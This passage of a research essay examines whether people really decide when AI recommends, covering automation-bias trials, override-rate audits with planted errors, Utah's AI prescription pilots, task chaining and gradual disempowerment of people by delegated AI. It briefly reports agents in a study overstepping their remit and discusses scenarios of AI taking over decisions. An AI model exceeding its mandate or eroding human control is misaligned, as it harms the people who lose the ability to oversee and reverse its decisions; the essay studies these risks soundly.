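Outside checks might be easier to arrange in banking. METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence and to publish it, but banking supervisors can usually demand internal records by law. A supervisor could ask every bank to rate the same twenty lending decisions on the same scale, then check the ratings against loan files. The supervisor would still have to find out what "a person approves" means at each bank.

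## Does human approval mean that a human decided?

At one bank, "a person approves" might mean that a loan officer reads the whole file and sometimes refuses a loan that the software recommended. At another, it might mean that an officer clicks through sixty recommendations in a morning. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from task descriptions alone and has to find out what the officers do when the software is wrong.

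### Automation bias

People often rely too heavily on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, and they usually test for it by giving participants advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often the participants follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI output, each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors got the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the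 six cases. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the gap on those was about twice as large, or 37 points. So in roughly a third of the cases with bad advice, changing what the AI recommended changed whether the doctor was right. That share is lower than the d of 0.72 for Herdağdelen and colleagues' analysts, but the analysts were choosing between options that the evidence left open, while the doctors had evidence that the advice was wrong.

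Other studies ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, which reveals who changed their mind. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, so the advice caused slightly more errors than it fixed.

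Experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, which the researchers report as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That probably understates the problem, because an expert can make this switch only if she starts out right and the AI is wrong. If that was true of 150 assessments, for example, the experts switched about a quarter of the time. Time pressure didn't make them switch more often, but when they switched under pressure, their estimates were further off.

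Much larger effects are possible. In an experiment reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

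These results may not carry over to ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used crowd workers with no knowledge of the task and no stake in it, while the other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point were also better than the general public at resisting bad advice. Their odds of following a wrong recommendation on easy identification tasks were about 60% lower.

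The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Doctors are therefore likely to agree with a hospital's software more often if they can agree with one click but must fill in a form to disagree.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassuring evidence from real clinics. It compared the notes of specialists who had help from a chatbot with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers conclude that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. This is good evidence that the chatbot didn't change the doctors' decisions much overall. But if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, their notes would look the same whether or not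 they copied it.

### Ignoring good advice

People can also make results worse by ignoring an AI that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six cases each and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. It also reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 would therefore have done much better, on average, if they had submitted its answers unchanged.

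Some of them may have read a good suggestion and rejected it, while others may never have asked a question that would have produced one. The trial's scores don't distinguish between these two cases. Later studies have had more favourable results for doctors using AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' work, and suggests that training helps.

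Goh and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that a low d is good. The doctors in their trial kept control of the diagnosis, which would have left at least some of the patients worse off if they had been real. Researchers need to record who decided the outcome separately from how good it was.

Asking people how much the AI influenced them gives some information about who decided the outcome, but less about whether relying on the AI was wise. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The 65 who improved and the 26 who got worse both rated the AI's influence higher than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Students whose accuracy changed seemed to notice that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had helped.

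### What an override rate can't show

Since overrides are easy to count, organisations often cite them as evidence of human control. The rate depends on three things:

r = f·c + (1 − f)·a

where r is the share of proposals that reviewers reject, f is the share that are flawed, c is the share of flawed ones they catch, and a is the share of sound ones they reject anyway. The table shows three invented offices with the same override rate.

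| Office | Flawed proposals | Flaws caught | Sound proposals rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful staff | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Poor software, hurried staff | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Poor software, staff who reject every fiftieth proposal unread | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

An auditor who sees only the last column can't tell which office the figures come from. A rising rate is also ambiguous, because the software may have got worse or the staff may have started to read what they are asked to approve.

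Planting errors solves much of this problem, because the organisation then knows which proposals are flawed. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to run such tests, but a benefits office or a hospital could do so too. Suppose an office plants flaws in 50 of 1,000 proposals, and its reviewers reject 20 of the 1,000. Even if all 20 rejected proposals contain planted flaws, the reviewers have caught only 40% of the planted flaws. If only half of the 20 do, they have caught 20%.

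This upper limit (r divided by f) is useful to an outsider, such as a regulator, who knows the two rates but can't see individual cases. Knowing the override rate from before the test narrows the estimate further. If reviewers rejected 2% of proposals before the test and still treat ordinary proposals the same way, then an overall rate that stays at 2% means they are catching only about 2% of the planted flaws. If they had caught 40%, the overall rate would have risen to 3.9%.

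The office itself can count how many planted errors get caught. It would need to plant a fair number, though, because catching 20 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 28% to 54%.

The result also depends on which errors the office plants. Reviewers will catch a loan to an applicant listed as 214 years old more easily than a loan based on a slightly overstated income. If the planted errors are cruder than the software's real ones, the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they know a test is under way, in which case the result won't reflect their usual performance. The office also has to make sure that no flawed decision takes effect, for example by using invented applicants.

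In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised AI agents during a simulated workday. The agents sometimes went beyond what they were supposed to do, and a person explicitly approved most of these oversteps. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their own decisions to grant agents permission. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a settled policy.

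One good result at the start is not enough either. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models reliance on an adviser as something that grows with use. If ε is the share of behaviour that follows the advice, then in the next period it is

(1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05 each month. Someone who follows the advice 10% of the time at first will follow it about 59% of the time a year later. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and nobody has estimated these numbers for a real office. But if reliance behaves even roughly like this, a catch rate from the week when the software arrived will soon be out of date.

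A reviewer could catch every error and still accept the AI's choice whenever two options are both reasonable, so even a perfect catch rate would not show that the reviewer decided those cases. An organisation could therefore test the same reviewers with planted errors in clear cases and with recommendations chosen by coin flip, like those of Herdağdelen and colleagues, in borderline cases.

### Utah's prescription pilots

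Organisations rarely write down when a decision will stop needing a person. Utah has done so for acne treatment. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses a topical treatment. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's schedule.

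| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | – |

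The task description and the exposure score would stay the same throughout, even though physicians' control over prescriptions shrinks. In stage 1, two physicians can stop a prescription before it reaches the patient. In stage 2, a physician who disagrees can only end a treatment that has already begun, so d for these prescriptions is close to 1. In stage 3, no physician will ever look at most of them.

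The value of d in stage 1 is harder to know. Physicians have formal authority, but they might study each face or just confirm what the AI proposes. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Physicians who approved everything unread would agree with the AI 100% of the time, so inattentive review would help it pass. A few planted cases, such as a retinoid proposed for an invented patient who has said she is pregnant, would make the test much stronger.

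Having two physicians review each case independently also helps, as an earlier Utah pilot illustrates. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to assess requests to renew prescriptions. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Human Progress adds that at least one of two physicians agreed in 97% of these cases.

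If the 91% is an average over both physicians, each rejected about 9% of the recommendations. If they had rejected recommendations at random, both would have rejected the same one in only 0.8% of cases (0.09 × 0.09). Both did so in 3% of cases, nearly four times as often. This suggests that the physicians were responding to something in the cases rather than approving and rejecting mechanically. It doesn't show that their decisions were right. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

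Doctronic's co-founder said that at this stage doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". If so, the doctors' role was to review that work, and judging by the figures, they appear to have taken it seriously at least some of the time.

The Doctronic pilot also shows why researchers should record what happened rather than what was planned. Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, after which the AI would act alone and doctors would check 10%. Five months later the pilot was still in its first stage. Nolla's third stage can't begin before 28 December 2026, given its minimum stage lengths, and may well begin later. The state's written approvals will give the actual dates.

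Utah's AI office and medical board disagree about how much judgment a renewal requires. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls the renewals routine, guideline-based and administrative. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that each refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. If the office is right, people made the judgment when they wrote the guidelines, and the AI mostly applies them. The board's view would mean that software is taking over a consequential judgment that has been labeled administrative. Counting how often two doctors disagree about the same renewal would help to settle this, since a clear guideline should produce little disagreement. By the calculation above, they disagreed in about 12% of the cases where the AI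 recommended renewal, which gives the board some support.

The stakes of the acne pilot are low. Most harm from an acne cream is mild and reversible, patients can still see a dermatologist, and the legal permission expires after twelve months unless the state extends it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The pilot would barely affect a weighted measure such as D. But the same three stages could apply to other treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla is exploring birth control, and that the company's chief medical adviser sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza.

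### Chains of tasks

In Utah a regulator has to agree before a check is removed, but in most workplaces a manager needs nobody's agreement and may remove one simply to save money. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* how this can happen even at a step that AI does badly.

They describe work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step manually, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also let AI run several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, and a person then checks only the output of the last one. If the check takes time t and the AI succeeds at each step with probability q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected cost of the chain is

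t / (q₁ × q₂ × … )

because the worker tries again until the whole chain succeeds. A longer chain fails more often but still needs only one check per attempt.

Their numerical example has three steps. Suppose the steps are a benefits officer going through a claimant's records, judging whether the claimant had a good reason for turning down a job, and writing the decision letter.

| Step | Time to do it manually | Time to check the AI | AI's chance of success |
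|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the records | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Judge the reason | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Write the letter | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken alone, the judgment should stay with the officer, since she can make it in 6 minutes, while getting an acceptable answer from the AI takes 3.5/0.3, or about 12 minutes. She should also go through the records herself and leave only the letter to the AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But having the AI do all three steps in one chain takes only 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The fastest arrangement therefore gives the AI a judgment that it gets wrong 70% of the time, and the officer never checks that judgment separately.

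This is another reason a low exposure score doesn't rule out delegation. The firm hands over the judgment because of the steps before and after it.

One remedy would be to end the chain at the judgment, have the officer check it, and then have the AI write the letter as a separate step. With the same numbers, this takes 3.5/(0.95 × 0.3) + 4/0.9, or 16.7 minutes, which is only about 7% longer than the full chain. In this example, having the officer check the AI's decision adds much less time than having her decide for herself. Other numbers would give other results, and the officer could still approve the judgment without thinking about it.

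The theory assumes that checking the final output reveals any mistake in the chain. That is plausible for a program that crashes if any part is wrong, but much less so for a decision letter, which can be clear and polite but based on a misjudged excuse. Suppose the officer notices only when the letter itself is badly written. She then accepts the AI's work after an average of 4.4 minutes (4/0.9), and about 72% of the letters she accepts contain a mistake from an earlier step. In the office's time records, this would look like a large gain in productivity.

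Similarly, software practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they understood a coding agent mainly through what they could see and review, such as its output and logs. They were less sure about the decisions it made out of view.

By definition, chaining removes the points at which a person would have checked each step. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Demirer and colleagues combined Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings with Anthropic's usage data, and ordered the tasks using documented business processes and sequences generated by a language model. They found that people use AI for unbroken runs of tasks more often than chance would produce. Similar steps are also more likely to be done with AI in workflows where the neighbouring steps are.

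We would expect this if firms were building chains. But the usage data show only which tasks people do with AI, and someone who uses Claude for three tasks in a row may read each result before starting the next task. Records from agents would be better evidence because they can show where an agent stopped for a person and how long the person took to reply. If an agent used to stop for the officer at the judgment and now stops only at the letter, she has lost a chance to decide, even though she still approves every case.

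## Does delegating more judgment leave people with less power?

A benefits office that stops checking its software's judgments has handed over a decision, but it isn't obvious that anyone has lost power. The officer may only have been applying rules that parliament wrote. Parliament can still change those rules, and the office could bring the check back next week. Getting from a rising D to disempowerment takes four premises:

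1. AI settles a growing share of consequential decisions.
2. People used to exert influence by making those decisions.
3. They don't keep that influence in some other way.
4. They can't easily take the decisions back.

Even a perfect measurement of D would support only the first. The last reflects the point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people can realistically regain their influence.

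### Will AI settle more of the decisions?

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to delegate more judgment to AI. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. A company that insists on close human oversight may be slower and more expensive than its rivals. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, which would make AI more attractive even before it can do the work.

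Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society, but they expect this to happen only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Many consequential judgments, such as parole decisions, are open-ended in this sense because nobody can check straight away whether they were right.

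Utah's prescription pilots are mixed evidence on how quickly organisations delegate judgment to AI. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage after five months, which fits the idea that organisations change slowly. But the state let AI issue first-time prescriptions less than four years after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for medicine. Organisations can also delegate judgments that AI makes badly, as the chaining model showed, so weak performance on open-ended tasks is only a partial barrier to delegation.

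Kapoor and colleagues' argument is mostly about speed. If D rises slowly, institutions have more time to adapt, but D could still end up high.

### Did the decisions carry any influence?

Some decisions gave the people who made them very little power. If a loan officer applies her bank's credit policy line by line, any colleague would approve the same applicants, so she loses almost no influence when software takes over.

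Researchers could look for such cases by giving several officers the same files and seeing whether they agree. But agreement wouldn't prove that the officers had no influence. Every officer in a benefits office might refuse to cut off a dying man's payments, and ministers might never propose a rule requiring it because they expect staff to refuse. That influence would become visible only if someone gave an order that the staff found intolerable. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing implicit restraints like this one, which they argue eventually brought down even abhorrent regimes that failed to meet basic needs.

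Routine decisions may carry more influence than their stakes weights suggest. The staff's ability to refuse as a group could matter a lot to society, even though each payment matters little.

People can also give up a skill without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She depends on it to find the route but still chooses where to go.

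### Delegation as a gain

People often gain power by delegating. An employer with a hundred staff can achieve far more of her goals than she could alone, and voters influence laws they don't have time to read by electing people to write them. The employer and the voters set the goals and can take back the authority they delegated. On this view, a bank that lets AI decide every loan application may have as much control as one whose chief executive hasn't personally approved a loan in years.

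In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues what people want) could increase our effective control, and refusing could be a grave mistake. He also expects income to keep going to people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them.

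Some research on groups suggests that delegation can help. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model in which artificial delegates spread influence more equally and satisfied minorities more often. It also describes experiments in which choosing an agent in advance worked as a commitment, because participants couldn't change course on impulse. However, this benefit requires people to give up the power to intervene for a while, which is harmless in a short game with known rules but riskier in a government ministry.

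The comparison with employees also has limits. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that managers and staff share training and unwritten knowledge about their organisation. A manager can ask an employee whether she sees why something matters, and correct her if she doesn't. People have to spell out those reasons for an AI agent in advance, in a form they can inspect later. An AI can also answer the manager's question, but a fluent answer may be a poor guide to what the AI will do next.

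A manager also needs a reason to withdraw a mandate, and she may never find one if she learns about the lending system's performance mainly from the system's own reports. Park cites economic research in which competition between advocates limits selective reporting, partly because the losing side can appeal. A bank could try something similar by having another vendor's AI argue against the lending system's recommendations.

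Someone can keep the formal right to withdraw and still lose the ability to do so. *Also very rough response*, a reply to Davidson, gives the example of the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name even though the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another participant in the discussion objected that kings lost their powers through rebellions and executions rather than quietly. That is a fair criticism of the example, and it suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing power. But most people don't have armies to resist with, as kings did.

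### Power passing to fewer people

Davidson accepts that AI could concentrate economic power among a few people, but he doubts that everyone would lose it. He argues that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that if their AI advisers were truthful, these people would learn that they were going to lose power and could coordinate to stop it. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite technically aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

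The replies suggest some ways even those leaders could lose control. A government's AI systems might serve the state as an institution, leaving officials to approve whatever the systems propose. Leaders might fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. They might also knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. These possibilities seem coherent, but nobody has good evidence of how likely they are.

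We need to measure the loss of human influence separately from its concentration. People lose influence when they collectively control less, but influence can become concentrated in fewer people even if they control as much as before in total. D can't serve as a measure of both, as a hypothetical banking sector shows.

| How the banks decide on loans | D | Who has influence over them |
|---|---|---|
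| 10,000 officers use their own judgment | 0 | 10,000 officers |
| Software applies precise rules that five executives wrote | 0 | Five executives |
| Software interprets vague instructions and nobody checks | 1 | Perhaps the vendor's staff, perhaps nobody |

Replacing officers with precise rules removes 10,000 people's say in lending but does not change D. Moving to vague instructions brings D to 1, but it is unclear who, if anyone, gained the influence.

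Power can also become more concentrated while everyone's tools improve. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) imagines that individuals hold 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. If AI then doubles what each individual can achieve but multiplies what corporations and states can achieve by five, the individuals' share falls to 37.5% (120 out of 320).

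The multipliers are invented, but Kulveit gives reasons to expect a gap like this. Large organisations can buy more computing power, and their AI systems can share information and work towards one goal. Companies currently rely on human brains to think too, so an individual can sometimes outsmart them. He still thinks personal AI representatives would help, but believes people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

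One person's gain can also directly reduce someone else's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moves boxes around a grid to help a user while a bystander pursues its own goals. They measured influence as the mutual information between an agent's actions and where things end up, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A bystander who is equally likely to choose either of two doors has one bit of influence if the doors lead to different rooms, and zero if the assistant has moved the boxes so that both doors lead to the same room.

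The assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander, and the assistant's objective made a large difference. These percentages don't measure how often this happens in offices, but the mechanism is plausible there. In Yang and colleagues' example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to coordinate, but a study of the manager's own tasks would record only her gain.

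### Could people take the decisions back?

Companies sometimes reverse this delegation. Ford relied increasingly on automated quality checks, was disappointed with the results, and turned to about 350 veteran engineers. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, reports that Ford put them back on quality work in June. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) describes Ford hiring, promoting or bringing back the engineers over three years, which sounds more gradual.

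It is hard to say how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites studies in which about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision, but that share may include companies that regretted the decision without reversing it. SmarterArticles reports a survey by the company SHL in which 19% of employed Americans said that AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them to return. If that held for the whole workforce, it would be about 30 million people, which is difficult to believe.

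Firms may find it harder to change course when their competitors don't. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a sector with N identical firms. Automating a task saves a firm s in costs, but the worker who loses the job has less to spend, which costs the sector ℓ in sales. The firm bears only ℓ/N of that loss. If k measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate, each firm automates a fraction

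(s − ℓ/N) / k

of its tasks, although the firms would all make more profit if each stopped at

(s − ℓ) / k

In the illustration, s is 0.7 of a wage and ℓ is 0.35. With ten firms and k = 1, each firm would automate 66.5% of its tasks instead of 35%. Each firm does best by automating this much whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back would collapse. In the model, only a tax on automation fully solves the problem.

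The model is about replacing workers, and a firm could automate most of its tasks while people still make its important decisions. The firms in the model also choose only once, whereas firms that meet repeatedly can sometimes keep an agreement going. But a similar problem could affect judgment. A bank that keeps training loan officers pays the whole cost, while every bank benefits from having more people who can assess a loan.

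Governments don't face the same competition, but they may still struggle to take back decisions they have delegated to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise, the lost skills and the money already spent make the delegation harder to revoke. Outside vendors can reduce a government's control further. Ford could change course because it could still find experienced engineers, but a ministry that had let all its experts go might have nobody to take over the decisions.

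### Where the next evaluators come from

Gan's paper, the source of the execution scores, also contains a model of how people become able to judge work. Junior staff do execution work, run into errors and learn what a correct result requires. If AI does that work, firms may hire fewer juniors, and the juniors they do hire may get less practice. The number of senior evaluators follows

S(t + 1) = (1 − δ)·S(t) + μ·N(t − L)

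where S is the number of seniors, δ is the share who leave each year, N is the number of novices, L is how many years a novice takes to become senior, and μ converts novices into new seniors.

In a hypothetical profession with 1,000 seniors, 33 leave each year and 33 former novices replace them. Novices take ten years to become senior, and firms halve their junior hiring in 2022.

| Year | Senior evaluators |
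|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,000 |
| 2032 | 1,000 |
| 2042 | About 860 |
| 2053 | About 750 |
| Eventually | 500 |

The decline doesn't begin for the first ten years, because everyone who becomes senior in that time started before the cut. Half of the eventual decline then takes about another 21 years. The 21-year figure comes from the 3.3% departure rate in Gan's illustrative scenario and doesn't depend on how sharply hiring falls. Gan also tries lags of 6 and 15 years, which would put the start of the decline in 2028 or 2037.

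Gan calls this a scenario rather than an estimate. The prediction is untested, because the data end in 2025 and the decline would begin in 2028 at the earliest. A drop in the number of seniors wouldn't be very specific evidence for it either, since any model in which seniors start as juniors predicts one. The more distinctive prediction is that each senior will also have worse judgment, because they have had less practice.

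Researchers dispute even the first step, that AI has reduced junior hiring. Gan cites payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. But Gan also cites research suggesting that remote work may explain much of this pattern, as Cerina and colleagues suggested for job ads. Gan's own test found no effect on young people's employment, though it left out those who never got into the occupation.

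People might also learn to judge in other ways, such as studying an AI's mistakes or working through simulated cases. Some firms may keep training juniors anyway. Illingworth reports that IBM is tripling its graduate hiring even though its AI agent answers 94% of queries to its human resources department.

If Gan's model is roughly right, a tracker that measures only current decisions would give no warning for years. Most senior reviewers in 2030 would have trained before generative AI, so they might do well at catching planted errors while D stayed flat. The number of seniors would begin to fall in 2032, and extra juniors hired that year wouldn't become senior until 2042.

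### Influence outside paid work

Databases of jobs also leave out what people do as shoppers, voters and parents. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If AI assistants chose most of what people buy, they would steer much of what firms produce.

Sharma and colleagues found some of this delegation in private life. In the Claude conversations they studied, some users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send them with little or no change. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was about as common in conversations about society and culture as in those about health.

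Culture is harder to measure because it affects what people want. Davidson argues that people with money will still control culture through what they choose to watch and read. *Also very rough response* replies that culture largely sets those preferences, so whoever produces most of it also shapes demand. It cites anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money but influence far richer readers. Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, which could preserve human influence but may leave it with a small group.

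Ownership matters for a similar reason. Someone who lives on investments can have a high income without making any decisions at work. But as another reply to Davidson points out, a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If most people lived on dividends or state payments, they would depend much more on whoever protects those payments.

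People in a country could therefore delegate little judgment at work and still lose much of their power. A hypothetical Country A requires a person to decide every loan, diagnosis and benefit claim, and tests with planted errors and randomised recommendations confirm that people really do, so D is 0.05. But most government revenue comes from foreign AI companies that rent land and buy electricity for their data centres, so ministers hardly need citizens' taxes. Most people let the same two AI assistants choose their news, their purchases and the party they vote for. Parliament has given up trying to restrict the assistants because the companies would leave if it did. Citizens no longer have much power to change the country's laws, even though officials still make careful decisions under them.

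In Country B, AI settles most loans, prescriptions and benefit claims, and D is 0.8. Citizens own the systems through a public fund, and parliament sets their goals after widely followed public debates. Anyone can appeal to an official who has the time and authority to reach a different decision. Each office also works without AI for one month a year so that its staff stay in practice. Last year parliament shut down an unpopular benefits system within a week. If Country B dropped the month without AI to save money, D would stay at 0.8, but in thirty years parliament might want to shut down another system and find that nobody could take over its work.

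## What would a usable indicator look like, and what could it support?

An indicator of disempowerment should report D alongside some measure of whether people could take the decisions back, because a government that ranked Countries A and B by D alone would worry about the wrong one. No government seems to publish either measure, but most of what is needed to estimate D already exists.

### Putting the parts together

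A statistical office could start by listing classes of decision. It could draw the list from O*NET, which covers most occupations, and use Gan's scores to pick out tasks that consist mainly of judging and that AI can already do well. In some sectors, specialists would write a better list. A banking supervisor, for example, can define the decisions to freeze an account, set a credit limit or call in a loan early more precisely than an O*NET task statement does.

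Auditors can then use records of AI use to see where AI is present and decide where to look. AI companies' logs cover only their own customers, so the office would also have to ask organisations what software they run. It should audit a few classes with no recorded use as well, in case the records are incomplete.

Next, auditors test whether people or the AI settle the outcomes by varying the AI's recommendations in borderline cases and planting errors in clear ones. This step is the most expensive, but without it the office would only be measuring use of the AI.

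Finally, someone has to set the stakes weights. Like O*NET's ratings, scores from 1 to 5 would have no natural units, so it would be better to ask a panel of experts for comparisons, such as how many wrongly refused refunds are as bad as one wrongly refused loan. The panel should also include people who have been refused loans, since their answers may differ from the experts'. The office should publish the spread of answers, because the weights can change the result a lot.

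### One firm's numbers

Suppose a car maker also lends money to its customers. In one year it makes 1,000 decisions about refunds and 100 about loans, and it decides to close a plant.

| Decision | Number | Stakes weight | Share AI settles | Total stakes | Stakes AI settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1,000 | 1 | 90% | 1,000 | 900 |
| Loans | 100 | 20 | 30% | 2,000 | 600 |
| Plant closure | 1 | 5,000 | 0% | 5,000 | 0 |
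| Total | 1,101 | – | – | 8,000 | 1,500 |

If every decision counts equally, AI settles 930 of 1,101, or 84%. When decisions are weighted by stakes, D is 1,500/8,000, or 19%. Readers who saw only one of these numbers might think that AI ran the company or that it was a minor helper, depending on which one they saw.

Now suppose AI had settled half of the closure decision, perhaps because the board decided to close a plant and the AI effectively chose which one. D would be 4,000/8,000, or 50%. The unweighted share would still be about 84%, because only half of one decision out of 1,101 would have changed.

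The weighted figure is better at detecting the change that matters most, but it depends heavily on the panel's weight of 5,000 for the closure. With a weight of 500, D would have started at 43%, and with 50,000 it would have started at 3%. In all three cases it would end at 50%. The closure therefore raises D by 7, 31 or 47 percentage points, depending on a weight that no data can settle. Mouchel and colleagues found a similar problem with exposure scores, and recommend that anyone using such an index for policy report the results under alternative choices.

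D can also change without anyone delegating anything new. In a year when the car maker closes no plant, its D is 1,500/3,000, or 50%. If it closes one the following year and the board makes the whole decision itself, D falls to 19%. A newspaper might misread that fall as people taking back control of the company.

Separate series for low, medium and high stakes avoid most of these problems. The car maker would report 90%, 30% and 0%, and the AI's role in the closure would raise the high-stakes series from 0% to 50%. The panel would only need to agree that closing a plant is high-stakes, which is much easier than choosing between 500 and 50,000. Some cases would still be hard to place, such as a small change to a video site's rankings.

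### How many decisions would auditors have to check?

One firm makes too few important decisions to give a reliable percentage, so the office would have to pool many firms. The number of decisions it needs in each wave of audits is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are AI's share before and after. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 20% to 25%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 decisions per wave.

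That assumes auditors can tell for each decision whether AI settled it. If they instead assign recommendations by coin flip, some agreement happens by chance, so when d rises from 20% to 25%, agreement rises only from 60% to 62.5%. Detecting that increase takes about 6,000 decisions per wave.

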